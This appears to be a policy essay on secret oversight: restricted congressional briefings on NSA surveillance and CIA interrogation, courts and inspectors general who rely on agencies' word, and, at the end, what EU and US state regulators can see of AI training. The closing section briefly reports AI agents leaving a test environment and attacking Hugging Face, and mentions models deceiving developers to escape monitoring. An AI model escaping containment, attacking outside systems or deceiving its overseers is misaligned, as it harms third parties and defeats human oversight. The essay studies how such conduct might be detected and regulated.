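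The Pentagon briefs the senior members of the defense committees on waived programs through a separate channel. The committees' staff directors may also have access, so these legislators may have more help than the Gang of Eight usually gets.

| | Gang of Eight | Gang of Four | Waived programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Covert action statute | Custom, defended by the "due regard" clause | Title 10 and Pentagon policy |
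| Trigger | President determines that extraordinary circumstances require it | Agency considers an intelligence activity too sensitive for the full committees | Secretary determines that normal reporting would harm national security |
| Staff | No ban in the statute, but administrations have often excluded them | Same | Staff directors and one security manager per committee |
| Notes | No ban in the statute, but critics say members may not take them | Briefings usually oral | No rule in the statute |
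| Consulting colleagues | No ban in the statute, but administrations have told members not to | Same | Anybody else needs approval from the secretary or deputy secretary for access |
| Deadline for telling the full committee | 180 days, unless the president gives new reasons | None | None |

The eight and the four therefore accept limits that Congress never enacted. During the 1980 debate, the bill's Senate manager, Walter Huddleston, said the eight leaders would decide when to inform the full committees. The committees were supposed to write procedures for this, but the Congressional Research Service found no general procedures in their rules. When Bayh was chairman, he and his Republican counterpart, Barry Goldwater, kept some of what they heard to themselves and passed other matters on to the committee.

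The committees' own rules also favor sharing. *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence* (Cumming 2006) points out that every member of each committee may see all the papers it receives. But an oral briefing produces no papers, so if the members who attend take no notes, their colleagues have no record to request.

### Four years of secret briefings

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications without a court order if it had reason to believe one party was linked to al-Qaeda. He also authorized other activities, including collecting large amounts of data about Americans' communications, according to *Turf Wars* (Block, 2020). Bush renewed the authorization about every 45 days.

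White House officials and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed the Gang of Four on October 25. That date comes from the Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the internal watchdogs of the agencies involved. In December officials briefed Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens, the senior members of the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, most likely because it handled the NSA's money. Emptywheel's blog post *FISA and the Warrantless Wiretap Briefings* (2008) counts only one briefing for the whole Gang of Eight, on March 10, 2004, before the program became public.

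Jay Rockefeller became the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee in January 2003. His staff said he heard nothing about the surveillance until July 17 (UPI, 2005). That day he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, saying that the activities raised "profound oversight issues" and that he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney". Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities" (quoted in Media Matters, 2006). He kept a copy and released it in December 2005, after the *New York Times* revealed the program.

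Senator Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, gave a different account. He told reporters that he and Rockefeller had attended many briefings together and that he could not recall Rockefeller objecting. In The Washington Times (2005), Roberts said that Rockefeller had often expressed "vocal support" to Cheney, most recently two weeks earlier. Neither senator produced minutes, so the public had to judge from Rockefeller's letter and Roberts's memory.

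Hayden and Rockefeller may both have been telling the truth. Hayden told the inspectors general that he had answered questions for as long as members had them, and that nobody ever suggested stopping the program. Rockefeller's letter did not ask Cheney to stop it either. A legislator who cannot evaluate a program lacks a good basis for either endorsing it or demanding its end, so in practice the program continues.

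Bush said in January 2006 that the members had been able to express approval or disapproval. Some Democrats replied that they had never approved anything, according to Shrader's Associated Press report, *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals*. Participants also disagreed about how much the members had heard. A source told Fox News (*Intel Panels Hear From NSA Director*) that Nancy Pelosi's briefings covered only the warrantless interception, while several officials said leaders had learned "the totality of what the NSA was doing".

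The best evidence of what Rockefeller lacked comes from the Justice Department, where Bush also restricted access. For the program's first year and a half, a single lawyer in the department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, wrote the opinions supporting it, and his supervisor did not know about the program. Yoo argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the 1978 law requiring court orders for such wiretaps, did not restrict the president in wartime. He did not mention the act's wartime provision, which allows surveillance without a court order for only 15 days after Congress declares war.

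Yoo's successor on the program, Patrick Philbin, noticed the omission in 2003. Philbin and a colleague also concluded that Yoo had described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately. By March 2004, several senior officials had nearly resigned over the dispute. The inspectors general found that the limits on access had prevented the department from properly reviewing the program's legality early on.

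A second lawyer found a serious flaw in Yoo's opinion by comparing it with a public statute. If Bush's officials had let the four members bring a committee lawyer to the briefings, that lawyer could have asked about the same provision in 2001, even without seeing the opinion.

### Did the law allow so narrow a briefing?

Cumming examined this question a month after the program became public. His reasoning turns on what kind of activity it was:

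1. The program's main purpose was apparently to gather intelligence, so it was not a covert action.
2. The Gang of Eight provision applies only to covert actions.
3. For all other intelligence activities, the law requires the president to keep "the congressional intelligence committees" informed, which means the committees and not only their leaders.
4. The "due regard" clause might allow an exception. But the Senate report explaining it refers to withholding "certain sensitive aspects" of a program, and does not expressly recognize a right to hide its existence.

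He concluded that the narrow briefings appeared inconsistent with the law. On this reading, briefing all eight leaders would not have satisfied the law either.

The administration replied that the "due regard" clause gave it flexibility over whom to tell. It also relied on precedent, quoting Cumming's observation that committee leaders had accepted restricted briefings over time. The law professor Heidi Kitrosser rejected both arguments in an article attached to *Testimony of Heidi Kitrosser* (Kitrosser 2008). She pointed out that Cumming had merely listed precedent among the arguments the executive might make, and that his only support for it was a complaint by Pelosi. She added that, in any case, a custom does not amend a statute.

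Her second point is stronger than her first. Bayh's account shows that committee leaders had accepted restricted briefings since the 1970s, so the custom was real. But Congress kept the word "committees" in the law in 1980 and again in 1991. The administration's broad reading of "due regard" would also make the careful limits on Gang of Eight briefings pointless, since officials could avoid those limits whenever they thought a matter was sensitive enough.

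In more recent disputes over late notice, the rules at issue also depend on the kind of activity. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees complained that nobody had told them beforehand. In January 2026 the Trump administration sent forces to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without first notifying Congress. The government openly acknowledged both operations, so the Gang of Eight provision was not the main rule. Critics relied on the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and to report within 48 hours. The resolution does not say which members he must consult, so a president can claim that a few telephone calls were enough.

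### Could the briefed members have acted?

The Bush administration argued that the briefings had been a real check. Dan Bartlett, a White House adviser, said members who thought they were hearing about illegal activity would have been "screaming from the mountaintops". Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said the claim that members could do nothing let them off too easily.

Kitrosser calls a restricted briefing an "information funnel" because officials give information to a small group instead of to the public or all of Congress. She considers funnels in general a sensible compromise between secrecy and openness. But she argues that the recipients must be able to pass the information on when necessary, which she calls "successive funneling".

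The Senate intelligence committee can vote to publish classified information. The president then has five days to object, and if he does, the question can go to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session before voting in public. The House has a similar procedure. When the administration told only four members and forbade them to tell the rest, it also kept this process from starting, because a committee cannot vote to publish something it has never heard about.

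Even full committees had little incentive to use these powers. When Kitrosser testified in 2008, reports indicated that neither committee had ever used its procedure for publication. She points out that secret work brings legislators no electoral reward and that the executive can easily accuse them of endangering the country if they push for disclosure. Silence is usually the safest choice politically, and a briefing that forbids members to talk gives them an excuse for staying quiet.

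Another objection is that the few legislators who are briefed have little power to cut a program's funding. A Gang of Four had only four of the roughly 37 votes on the two intelligence committees, and would have to persuade colleagues to vote against a program it could not describe to them. For covert action, the Congressional Research Service suggests that the eight leaders could urge the committees not to refill the CIA's contingency reserve, but only if they first told the committees about the operation. A former committee lawyer whom Kitrosser quotes considered effective action "virtually impossible" for individual members, especially those in the minority, as Rockefeller was in 2003.

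A briefed member can still try to persuade the president. Representative Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who had led the House intelligence committee, called it "nuts" to say that presidents ignore complaints from briefed members. According to Block, Hoekstra said he had once complained to Bush and got a policy changed. But Hoekstra belonged to Bush's party, and although he had influence, he could not have stopped a president who disagreed with him.

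The administration first briefed both full intelligence committees on the surveillance program in May 2006. Bush's program ended early the next year. Congress then passed new surveillance laws in 2007 and 2008, and the 2008 law required the inspectors general's review. Newspapers had already exposed the program before the committees were briefed, and officials had begun to brief more members under that pressure, so the wider briefings don't explain all of these changes. The inspectors general counted 17 briefings in the four years before the press reports and about 32 in the 13 months after them.

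Even legislators with access to secret information did not always take an interest in the program. In March 2006 the Senate intelligence committee declined to investigate it. The Senate Judiciary Committee held several hearings, but it did not receive regular secret briefings and had less experience with secret material.

### The case for telling only a few

The executive's argument about leaks has some force, but many people already knew about the program. Hayden told the inspectors general that he had gathered 80 to 90 people in a conference room to explain what Bush had authorized. At the invented rate used earlier, one disclosure per thousand people, a group of 90 has an 8.6 percent chance of leaking, and adding 37 committee members raises it to 11.9 percent. The real increase was probably smaller, because people at the CIA, the FBI and private companies also took part, so more than 90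 people already knew. Kitrosser adds that researchers consider Congress fairly reliable with secrets, and that executive officials themselves leak for political reasons.

The White House also excluded people it had little reason to distrust. Attorney General John Ashcroft asked it to give access to his deputy, Larry Thompson, who was one of only two officials then authorized to approve applications to the surveillance court. Thompson never gained access, according to the inspectors general. When dozens of operators already know about a program, excluding the second-highest law officer reduces the risk of a leak only slightly but makes a legal objection much less likely.

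Speed is a better reason to limit briefings when an operation is short. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, officials told only the Gang of Eight, and not all of them at the same time. A leak could have gotten the raiders killed, and the operation was over in a night. The surveillance program continued for more than four and a half years before the full committees heard about it. Bush renewed it every 45 days, so he had more than 30 chances to reconsider whom to tell. The emergency after September 11 might justify waiting weeks to brief the full committees, but it does not explain why the delay continued through all those renewals.

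The claim that presidents would tell nobody without a restricted channel is the hardest to test. The Bush administration made this argument in 2007 when it opposed a bill requiring broader notice of covert actions, saying that an "all-or-nothing approach" would discourage officials from sharing sensitive information. Kitrosser accepts that this could happen. Iran–Contra is some evidence on the other side, because the Gang of Eight option already existed in 1986 and Reagan still told none of the eight about the arms sales. A restricted channel makes disclosure easier for a president who is willing to inform Congress, but it does little to make an unwilling president disclose anything.

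### How could restricted briefings work better?

Recording the briefings would be the easiest reform. In May 2006 the director of national intelligence declassified a list of 30 briefings attended by 31 members, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given*. The attendance records could show that Rockefeller and Roberts were in the same room, but not what either had said. Kitrosser proposes that members acknowledge each briefing in writing, with space to record their response. The note would have the same protection as the secret, and would make it harder for legislators to later claim falsely that they had objected, or for officials to claim that they had not.

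**Admitting cleared staff** would do more to improve members' understanding. Staff, unlike members of Congress, must pass background checks before they see classified information. Kitrosser suggests letting staff attend by default, unless the executive objects and agrees other terms with the members in writing. At the invented leak rate, adding four lawyers to the 90 people in Hayden's conference room would raise the chance of disclosure by about 0.4 percentage points. That risk seems worth taking, given that Philbin found the flaw in Yoo's opinion soon after he gained access. Representative Silvestre Reyes, a former chairman of the House committee, complained that he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings under Bush because the administration "called the shots".

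**A summary for the full committee** is already required for covert action. Since 2010, when the president restricts a finding to the Gang of Eight, he has had to tell all members of the intelligence committees and give them a general description of the finding, so they at least know there is something to ask about. Extending this rule to Gang of Four briefings would help when the sensitive part of a program is a technical method or the name of a source. It would have helped less with the warrantless surveillance, because a summary clear enough to alarm the committee would have revealed most of the secret.

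**Time limits** address programs that outlast the emergency that produced them. If the 180-day rule for covert action had existed in 2001 and covered the surveillance, it would have applied by April 23, 2002, four years before the full committees learned of the program. But the rule lets a president keep restricting briefings if he gives new reasons. Kitrosser would add a presumed date for releasing the information to the public, perhaps five to ten years after the briefing, which officials could postpone for good reason. Members would have more reason to ask questions if they expected voters to read their responses.

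In 2009 the House intelligence committee proposed letting the committees, instead of the president, decide how to restrict these briefings. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and the House gave way. The requirement to give written reasons and the 180-day rule came from the Senate's milder version. The Bush administration had made a similar threat in 2007, so presidents of both parties have defended their control over who is briefed.

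Block tries to avoid the veto by **giving the Gang of Eight formal powers**. The House and Senate would make the eight leaders a permanent joint committee through their own rules, which do not need a president's signature. The committee could issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or produce documents) and sue a president who unlawfully withheld a program from the intelligence committees. Courts usually dismiss such suits by individual legislators for lack of standing, the right to sue over one's own injury. Block argues that a committee acting with both chambers' express authority would have a better chance.

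A subpoena can also create political pressure without revealing the secret. In September 2019, Representative Adam Schiff, who chaired the House intelligence committee, publicly subpoenaed the acting director of national intelligence over a whistleblower complaint the director had withheld. The public learned that the complaint existed, and the dispute helped lead to President Trump's first impeachment.

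But Schiff's party controlled the House. Under Block's plan, the chairmen of the two intelligence committees would serve as the joint committee's chair and vice-chair, and both would have to agree to any subpoena or lawsuit. In July 2003 both chairmen were Republicans, like the president. Rockefeller could have brought his doubts to the joint committee, but it could not have demanded a document unless both chairmen agreed.

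## Who can check whether the overseers were told the truth?

Even with a lawyer beside him, Rockefeller would have heard only the administration's description of the surveillance program. Testing such a description requires comparing it with the program's records, which legislators rarely have the time or access to do themselves. They depend on a delegate who can see the records and report back.

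| Delegate | Access | Who can remove or stop the delegate | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA's inspector general | The agency's records and staff | The president can dismiss the inspector general. The CIA's director can halt an inquiry to protect vital security interests, but must give the intelligence committees reasons within seven days | Reports go to the director and the committees; the executive branch decides what the public may read |
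| Government Accountability Office | Records needed for a particular review. A 2011 intelligence directive generally excludes spying operations, analysis, counterintelligence and intelligence funding | Only Congress can remove the head of the office, who serves for 15 years | Publishes its unclassified reports; committees receive the rest |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | What the government files, and its answers to the judges' questions | The judges have life tenure | The executive branch reviews rulings for secrets before their release |
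| Whistleblower | Whatever the job involves | Supervisors can damage a career, although reprisals are illegal | May tell only authorized people |

The delegates with the best access tend to be the least independent. An inspector general can read almost anything but works inside the agency under review. The president cannot dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office, but that office sees little of what the spy agencies do.

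### A court that relied on the NSA's word

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court was independent and could give orders, but it could not see the program for itself. In May 2006 it first authorized the NSA to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Nearly all the records concerned people whom the FBI was not investigating. The court's *Order* (2009) explains that this alone would ordinarily have been grounds to refuse. The judges agreed because officials swore that the program was vital, and because strict rules limited how the NSA could use the records. Analysts could search them only with a telephone number for which they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to the groups under investigation.

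The NSA also kept an alert list of numbers, which its computers compared with the new records every day. In August 2006, the agency reported to the court that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it had met the standard. It gave a similar description in every later report until December 2008. In fact, the list included any number that interested the agency's counterterrorism analysts. On January 15, 2009, it held 17,835 numbers, and only 1,935 of them, about 11 percent, had met the standard.

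A tiny audit would have exposed this. If an outsider had picked two numbers at random from the January 2009 list and asked for the evidence behind each, there would have been an almost 99 percent chance that at least one had no approval. But the court had no investigators to draw the sample, and one the NSA picked would have been much less useful.

The judges learned of the problem only because the government reported it. In a memorandum that February, the U.S. government (2009) conceded that its descriptions had been inaccurate but argued that the court should not change its order. The NSA said some of its staff had thought the limits applied only to "archived" records. The court replied that this "strains credulity", because the NSA itself decided when to archive them.

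The NSA also blamed a misunderstanding. In 2006 one of its lawyers drafted the first report and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". Nobody corrected it, and the agency admitted that no single person fully understood the system. If this explanation is right, a harsher penalty for lying would not have helped. But the explanation came from the agency at fault. Its legal office had approved checking records not yet in the archive against numbers that did not meet the standard, so at least some of its lawyers knew about the practice.

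In another violation, 31 analysts searched the records in April 2008 with 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked. They did not realize which records they were searching. The NSA retrained them and changed the software, but two analysts used another 280 unchecked numbers between December and January.

On March 2, 2009, Judge Reggie Walton let the NSA keep collecting records but barred it from searching them for intelligence without the court's approval in each case, except to prevent an imminent threat to life. To regain normal access, the government had to review the whole system, show that it had tested its repairs, and provide a sworn statement from the FBI's director on the program's value. In nearly three years, the government could cite three preliminary investigations begun with the program's tips.

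This was a stronger response than most committees have given. The NSA could not use its records until it explained itself, which gave its managers a reason to look for faults. They soon found more of them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the NSA told the Justice Department on April 30 that analysts were still breaking the rules.

The public knew none of this for four years. In June 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about the program, President Obama assured Americans that the court's judges were "empowered to look over our shoulder" (the ABA Journal's *Surveillance court chief says it must rely on government*). In August, Walton, by then the presiding judge, said that the court was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information" it received and could not investigate violations itself (The Japan Times' *Secret court's effectiveness dependent on U.S.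 government being honest, top judge admits*, 2013). Walton was describing the court's access to information, not the authority Obama had described. The government released the 2009 order that September (the ACLU's *Order from the Foreign Intelligence Court*, 2013), after civil liberties groups had sued for it.

### Comparing the CIA's records with its testimony

The Senate Intelligence Committee went much further when it investigated the CIA's secret detention and interrogation program, which ran from 2002 to January 2009. At first, the agency briefed only the committee's chairman and vice chairman. Senator Bob Graham, the chairman in 2002, sent several follow-up questions. Officials knew he would leave in January and put off further briefings until he had gone, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program*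 (2014). The other members first heard about the program in September 2006, hours before President Bush announced it, as Senator Dianne Feinstein recalled in a speech to the U.S. Senate (2014).

The investigation began after the *New York Times* reported in December 2007 that CIA staff had destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations. Michael Hayden, who had moved from the NSA to run the CIA, told the committee that this had been acceptable partly because Congress had never asked for the tapes, which the committee had not known existed. He offered the CIA's written cables as a substitute. Four of the committee's staff read them and found descriptions of brutal, round-the-clock questioning that differed starkly from his testimony. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to examine the whole program.

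From early 2009 to late 2012, a small team worked through more than six million pages of cables, emails, memoranda and interview transcripts. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) explains that the CIA insisted they do this at a building it leased. At ten seconds a page, one person would need almost nine working years to get through them all, so the team can have studied only some of the pages closely. The full study runs to more than 6,700 pages and remains classified, but the committee published a summary of about 500 pages on December 9, 2014.

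To test whether the interrogations had worked, the team examined 20 successes the CIA had claimed, such as a foiled plot or a captured terrorist, and traced where the information in each case had come from. It applied the agency's own standard, that harsh methods had produced "otherwise unavailable" information. Feinstein, speaking after Reid in the Senate debate that day (Reid, 2014, *CIA Oversight Report*), said that none of the 20 claims held up. In each case, the government already had the information from another source, the detainee's information had played no part, or the plot was not a real threat.

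The team also compared what the agency had told its overseers with what its records showed. These are some of the main discrepancies Feinstein described.

| Who was told | What the CIA said | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Interrogators would start with the mildest techniques | They often used the harshest at once |
| Justice Department | The CIA vetted and trained its interrogators carefully | Some had no relevant training, and others had histories of violence |
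| Senate committee, 2004 | CIA interrogations were nothing like the abuse at Abu Ghraib, a US military prison in Iraq | At one site, guards kept detainees shackled in complete darkness |
| Senate committee, 2006 | The techniques did minimal harm | One detainee faced 17 days of nonstop interrogation and abuse; another went up to 180 hours without sleep |
| Vice President Cheney's counsel, 2003 | The CIA was not videotaping waterboarding | Tapes of earlier sessions existed |

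The CIA also kept the program from Secretary of State Colin Powell at first, because officials feared that he would "blow his stack".

The CIA's own inspector general had uncovered part of this ten years earlier. He reviewed the program in 2004, and in 2005 reported on the death of Gul Rahman, a detainee, at one of its sites. The agency gave both reports to the committee's chairman and vice chairman. Most other members did not yet know about the interrogations, so the findings went to the same few people who had received the restricted briefings. According to Feinstein, the CIA had also withheld information from the inspector general or given him false information.

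### What the CIA and the minority replied

The CIA's director, John Brennan, sent a reply in June 2013, and the CIA (2014) released it with the study. He agreed that the agency had been unprepared, had detained some people on a flawed legal basis, and had let contractors judge the success of techniques they had helped design. He also accepted that some of the agency's statements had been inaccurate, but denied that it had deliberately misled anyone. He maintained that the program had produced unique intelligence that helped save lives. He wrote that it was unknowable whether the CIA could have obtained this intelligence without harsh methods.

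Six Republicans on the committee objected more strongly in *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014), criticizing the team for not interviewing witnesses. A criminal investigation had made CIA staff reluctant to talk, but the investigation closed in August 2012, more than three months before the committee approved the study. Feinstein answered that the research was finished by then, and that the team had used the inspector general's interviews from when the program was running. But the committee kept revising its summary until 2014, so it could still have questioned the officials it accused.

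The minority also searched the records for themselves. The study claimed that the records gave "no indication" that the detainee Abu Zubaydah had provided information on the whereabouts of Ramzi bin al-Shibh, a senior al-Qaeda member. The minority cited documents in which Abu Zubaydah said bin al-Shibh had been in Kandahar in late 2001, and argued that this information helped lead to bin al-Shibh's capture. They also noticed that the study presented as fact some misconduct that the inspector general had reported only as allegations. The committee partly corrected that passage.

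Documents written at the time are good evidence that a statement was wrong but weaker evidence that the speaker knew it. A claim that six million pages contain "no indication" of something is only as reliable as the search behind it. The study's strongest finding is therefore that the CIA gave its overseers inaccurate information. Even the agency's former general counsel, Stephen Preston, conceded that it "fell well short" in keeping Congress informed, according to Techdirt's *The Senate Is Sitting On A Devastating Report*. The study's case for deliberate deception is strongest where emails record the motive, as with Powell, and weaker for Hayden, who insisted that he had passed on what he and the agency believed (PBS's *Former CIA head Hayden denies lying*).

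The investigators also learned that the agency they were investigating could watch them. In January 2014 the CIA told Feinstein that it had searched the computer network her staff used. Senator Ron Wyden later said the CIA's inspector general had confirmed that the search was unauthorized, according to ZNetwork's *Yes, Admits CIA Chief, We Spied on Senate Panel Investigating Torture*.

### The lawful route for a whistleblower

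An employee who knows that a briefing was false could save investigators years of work. Under a 1998 law and its later amendments, intelligence employees and contractors may report an "urgent concern" to Congress. This includes a serious breach of the law in an intelligence activity and a false statement to Congress about one. The procedure has several steps:

1. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
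2. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
3. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may still go to the committees. But the employee must first notify the agency head and follow security instructions, which normally come from the agency head through the inspector general.

An agency head can delay either of the last two steps, as the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, did with the second in 2019. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Michael Atkinson, had found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible. Maguire did not forward it within seven days, because Justice Department lawyers advised that it was not an urgent concern. Atkinson then told the committees in writing that a complaint existed, but did not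 describe it. That was enough for Schiff to issue the subpoena described earlier. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

The third step caused a similar dispute in 2026. In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint alleging that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had restricted access to an intelligence report for political reasons. Gabbard denied wrongdoing. The acting inspector general did not find the allegation credible, so the employee had to wait for security instructions from Gabbard before going to Congress. The person accused in the complaint therefore controlled part of its route to Congress. The complaint reached the Gang of Eight only in February 2026. The employee's lawyer accused Gabbard of stalling, but Gabbard said she had learned only in December that she needed to provide the instructions.

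### Inspectors general after January 2025

On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Pentagon and the State Department. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight, because Trump could have given the notice and dismissed them again a month later.

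The notice period is meant to give Congress time to object, but the ruling shows that it offers little protection once a president has ignored it. An inspector general can still read the agency's files. One who expects to be fired over an embarrassing report has a reason to be cautious, though some will publish it anyway. Legislators reading a favorable report can't easily tell whether it came from a cautious inspector or from one who would have reported embarrassing findings.

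The Government Accountability Office is better protected from the president, but it also lost its permanent head when Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025 and an acting successor took over.

### When can a delegate stand in for the overseer?

A delegate's report of no problem is useful only if he would probably have found and reported one. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a program is breaking its rules. To expose a violation, the delegate must see the relevant records, understand them, be willing to report the violation, and get the report to the overseer intact. If each of these is 90 percent likely, the delegate will expose about 66 percent of violations, and a clean report lowers the overseer's estimate from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If fear of dismissal cuts the delegate's willingness to report to 30 percent, a clean report lowers the estimate only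 to about 16 percent. These numbers are invented and assume that the delegate never raises a false alarm, but they illustrate why full access cannot make up for a delegate's fear of reporting.

The overseer can check much of this without seeing any secrets. Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the delegate is usually public. The delegate can list the documents managers refused to provide, and the overseer can require him to report directly, without the agency editing his reports first. The overseer should also ask whether the delegate chose his own sample, as nobody did with the NSA's alert list, and whether managers have kept the records he needs. At the site where Rahman died, the CIA kept few formal records of its detainees, so even an inspector with complete access could not have reconstructed everything that happened there.

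Overseers have a harder time judging whether a delegate understands what he reads. The NSA's lawyers had access to the telephone program and still reported on it inaccurately. One solution is to give the same access to a second delegate with different loyalties. The Republican minority played this role for the Senate study. They were plainly partisan, but they found errors that an outsider without the documents could not have found.

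A delegate is best suited to answering factual questions, such as whether analysts searched only approved numbers or whether testimony matched the cables, but can't settle whether a program justifies the harm it does to people's rights. Walton could ask the FBI's director what the telephone records had contributed, but somebody still had to decide whether three preliminary investigations justified keeping the records of people who were not under suspicion.

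## What do AI regulators see of training inside companies?

A company that trains AI models can keep its work secret without classifying anything. It owns the computers and the code, its employees sign confidentiality agreements, and it chooses which results to publish. AI regulators also lack the power over a company's budget that Congress has over funding for secret weapons.

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn input text into an output. A training run is the computation that produces a model or trains it further. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, as software adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program. Software or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights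 to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The company saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Long before release, the company may use a model in its own research, often as an agent that carries out a series of actions on a computer with little human direction.

Outsiders usually see only the model a company sells, not the training data, the scoring, the checkpoints or what the model did inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for withholding information: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing at that stage could not have caught the breakout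 of July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of uncontrolled AI that anyone could monitor without a company's help. They found 12, including conversations that users post online. But they rated the chance of spotting a model's unexpected outside connections as low unless a regulator had access to private data. They concluded that many of the most telling traces are in companies' own logs.

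### What the European Union may demand

The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator stronger powers than the American state laws do. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation on how it trained the model, what data it used, and how much compute the training run took, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). It must show this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. It must also publish a summary of the training data.

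The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, so the AI Office can hear about a training run before it ends. The company must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

If the AI Office wants to know more, its powers increase in steps:

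1. It can request the documentation and anything else it needs to judge whether the company is complying, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The Commission can ask for access to the model and even its source code.
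3. It can then require changes. Under *Article 93*, a company may instead offer commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who pointed out in September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Companies that withhold information or access can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same maximum as for breaking the underlying rules. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which should deter false answers if the AI Office has some chance of detecting them.

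The AI Office has been able to use these powers only since August 2, 2026, and by December it had publicly reported taking only the first step, requesting information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and the training-data summaries they had failed to publish. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24.

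The answers did not give the AI Office a full picture. On November 6, three months after its powers took effect, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents their agents had caused and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports, but that these gave no overall view and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

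The companies could also argue that the Act does not cover some of these events. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were using experimental models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents. If it does not, the AI Office has the least authority over new models before their release, when their behavior is least understood.

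### What the American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers less time to report incidents.

| Law | What the company discloses | To whom | When |
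|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation on training | AI Office | On request |
| EU AI Act | Notice of a model above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Within two weeks |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model | The public | Framework kept up to date; report by the time of release |
| SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
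| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework | The public | From 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred |

SB 53's report on internal use is unusual because it covers models that may never be released to the public. It gives California's emergency office regular information about a part of AI development that product testing misses. But the company assesses the risk, writes the summary and can choose a different reporting schedule. The public cannot obtain the summary through a records request. The law gives the office no power to inspect the model, so the office has little to check the summary against.

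The definition of a "critical safety incident" is also narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another organization's computers and copies files might meet neither set of conditions.

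California's and New York's penalties are small compared with the EU's. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of any company that qualifies as one. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Penalties this small might persuade a company to file its forms on time, but they would hardly influence a decision about a model worth billions.

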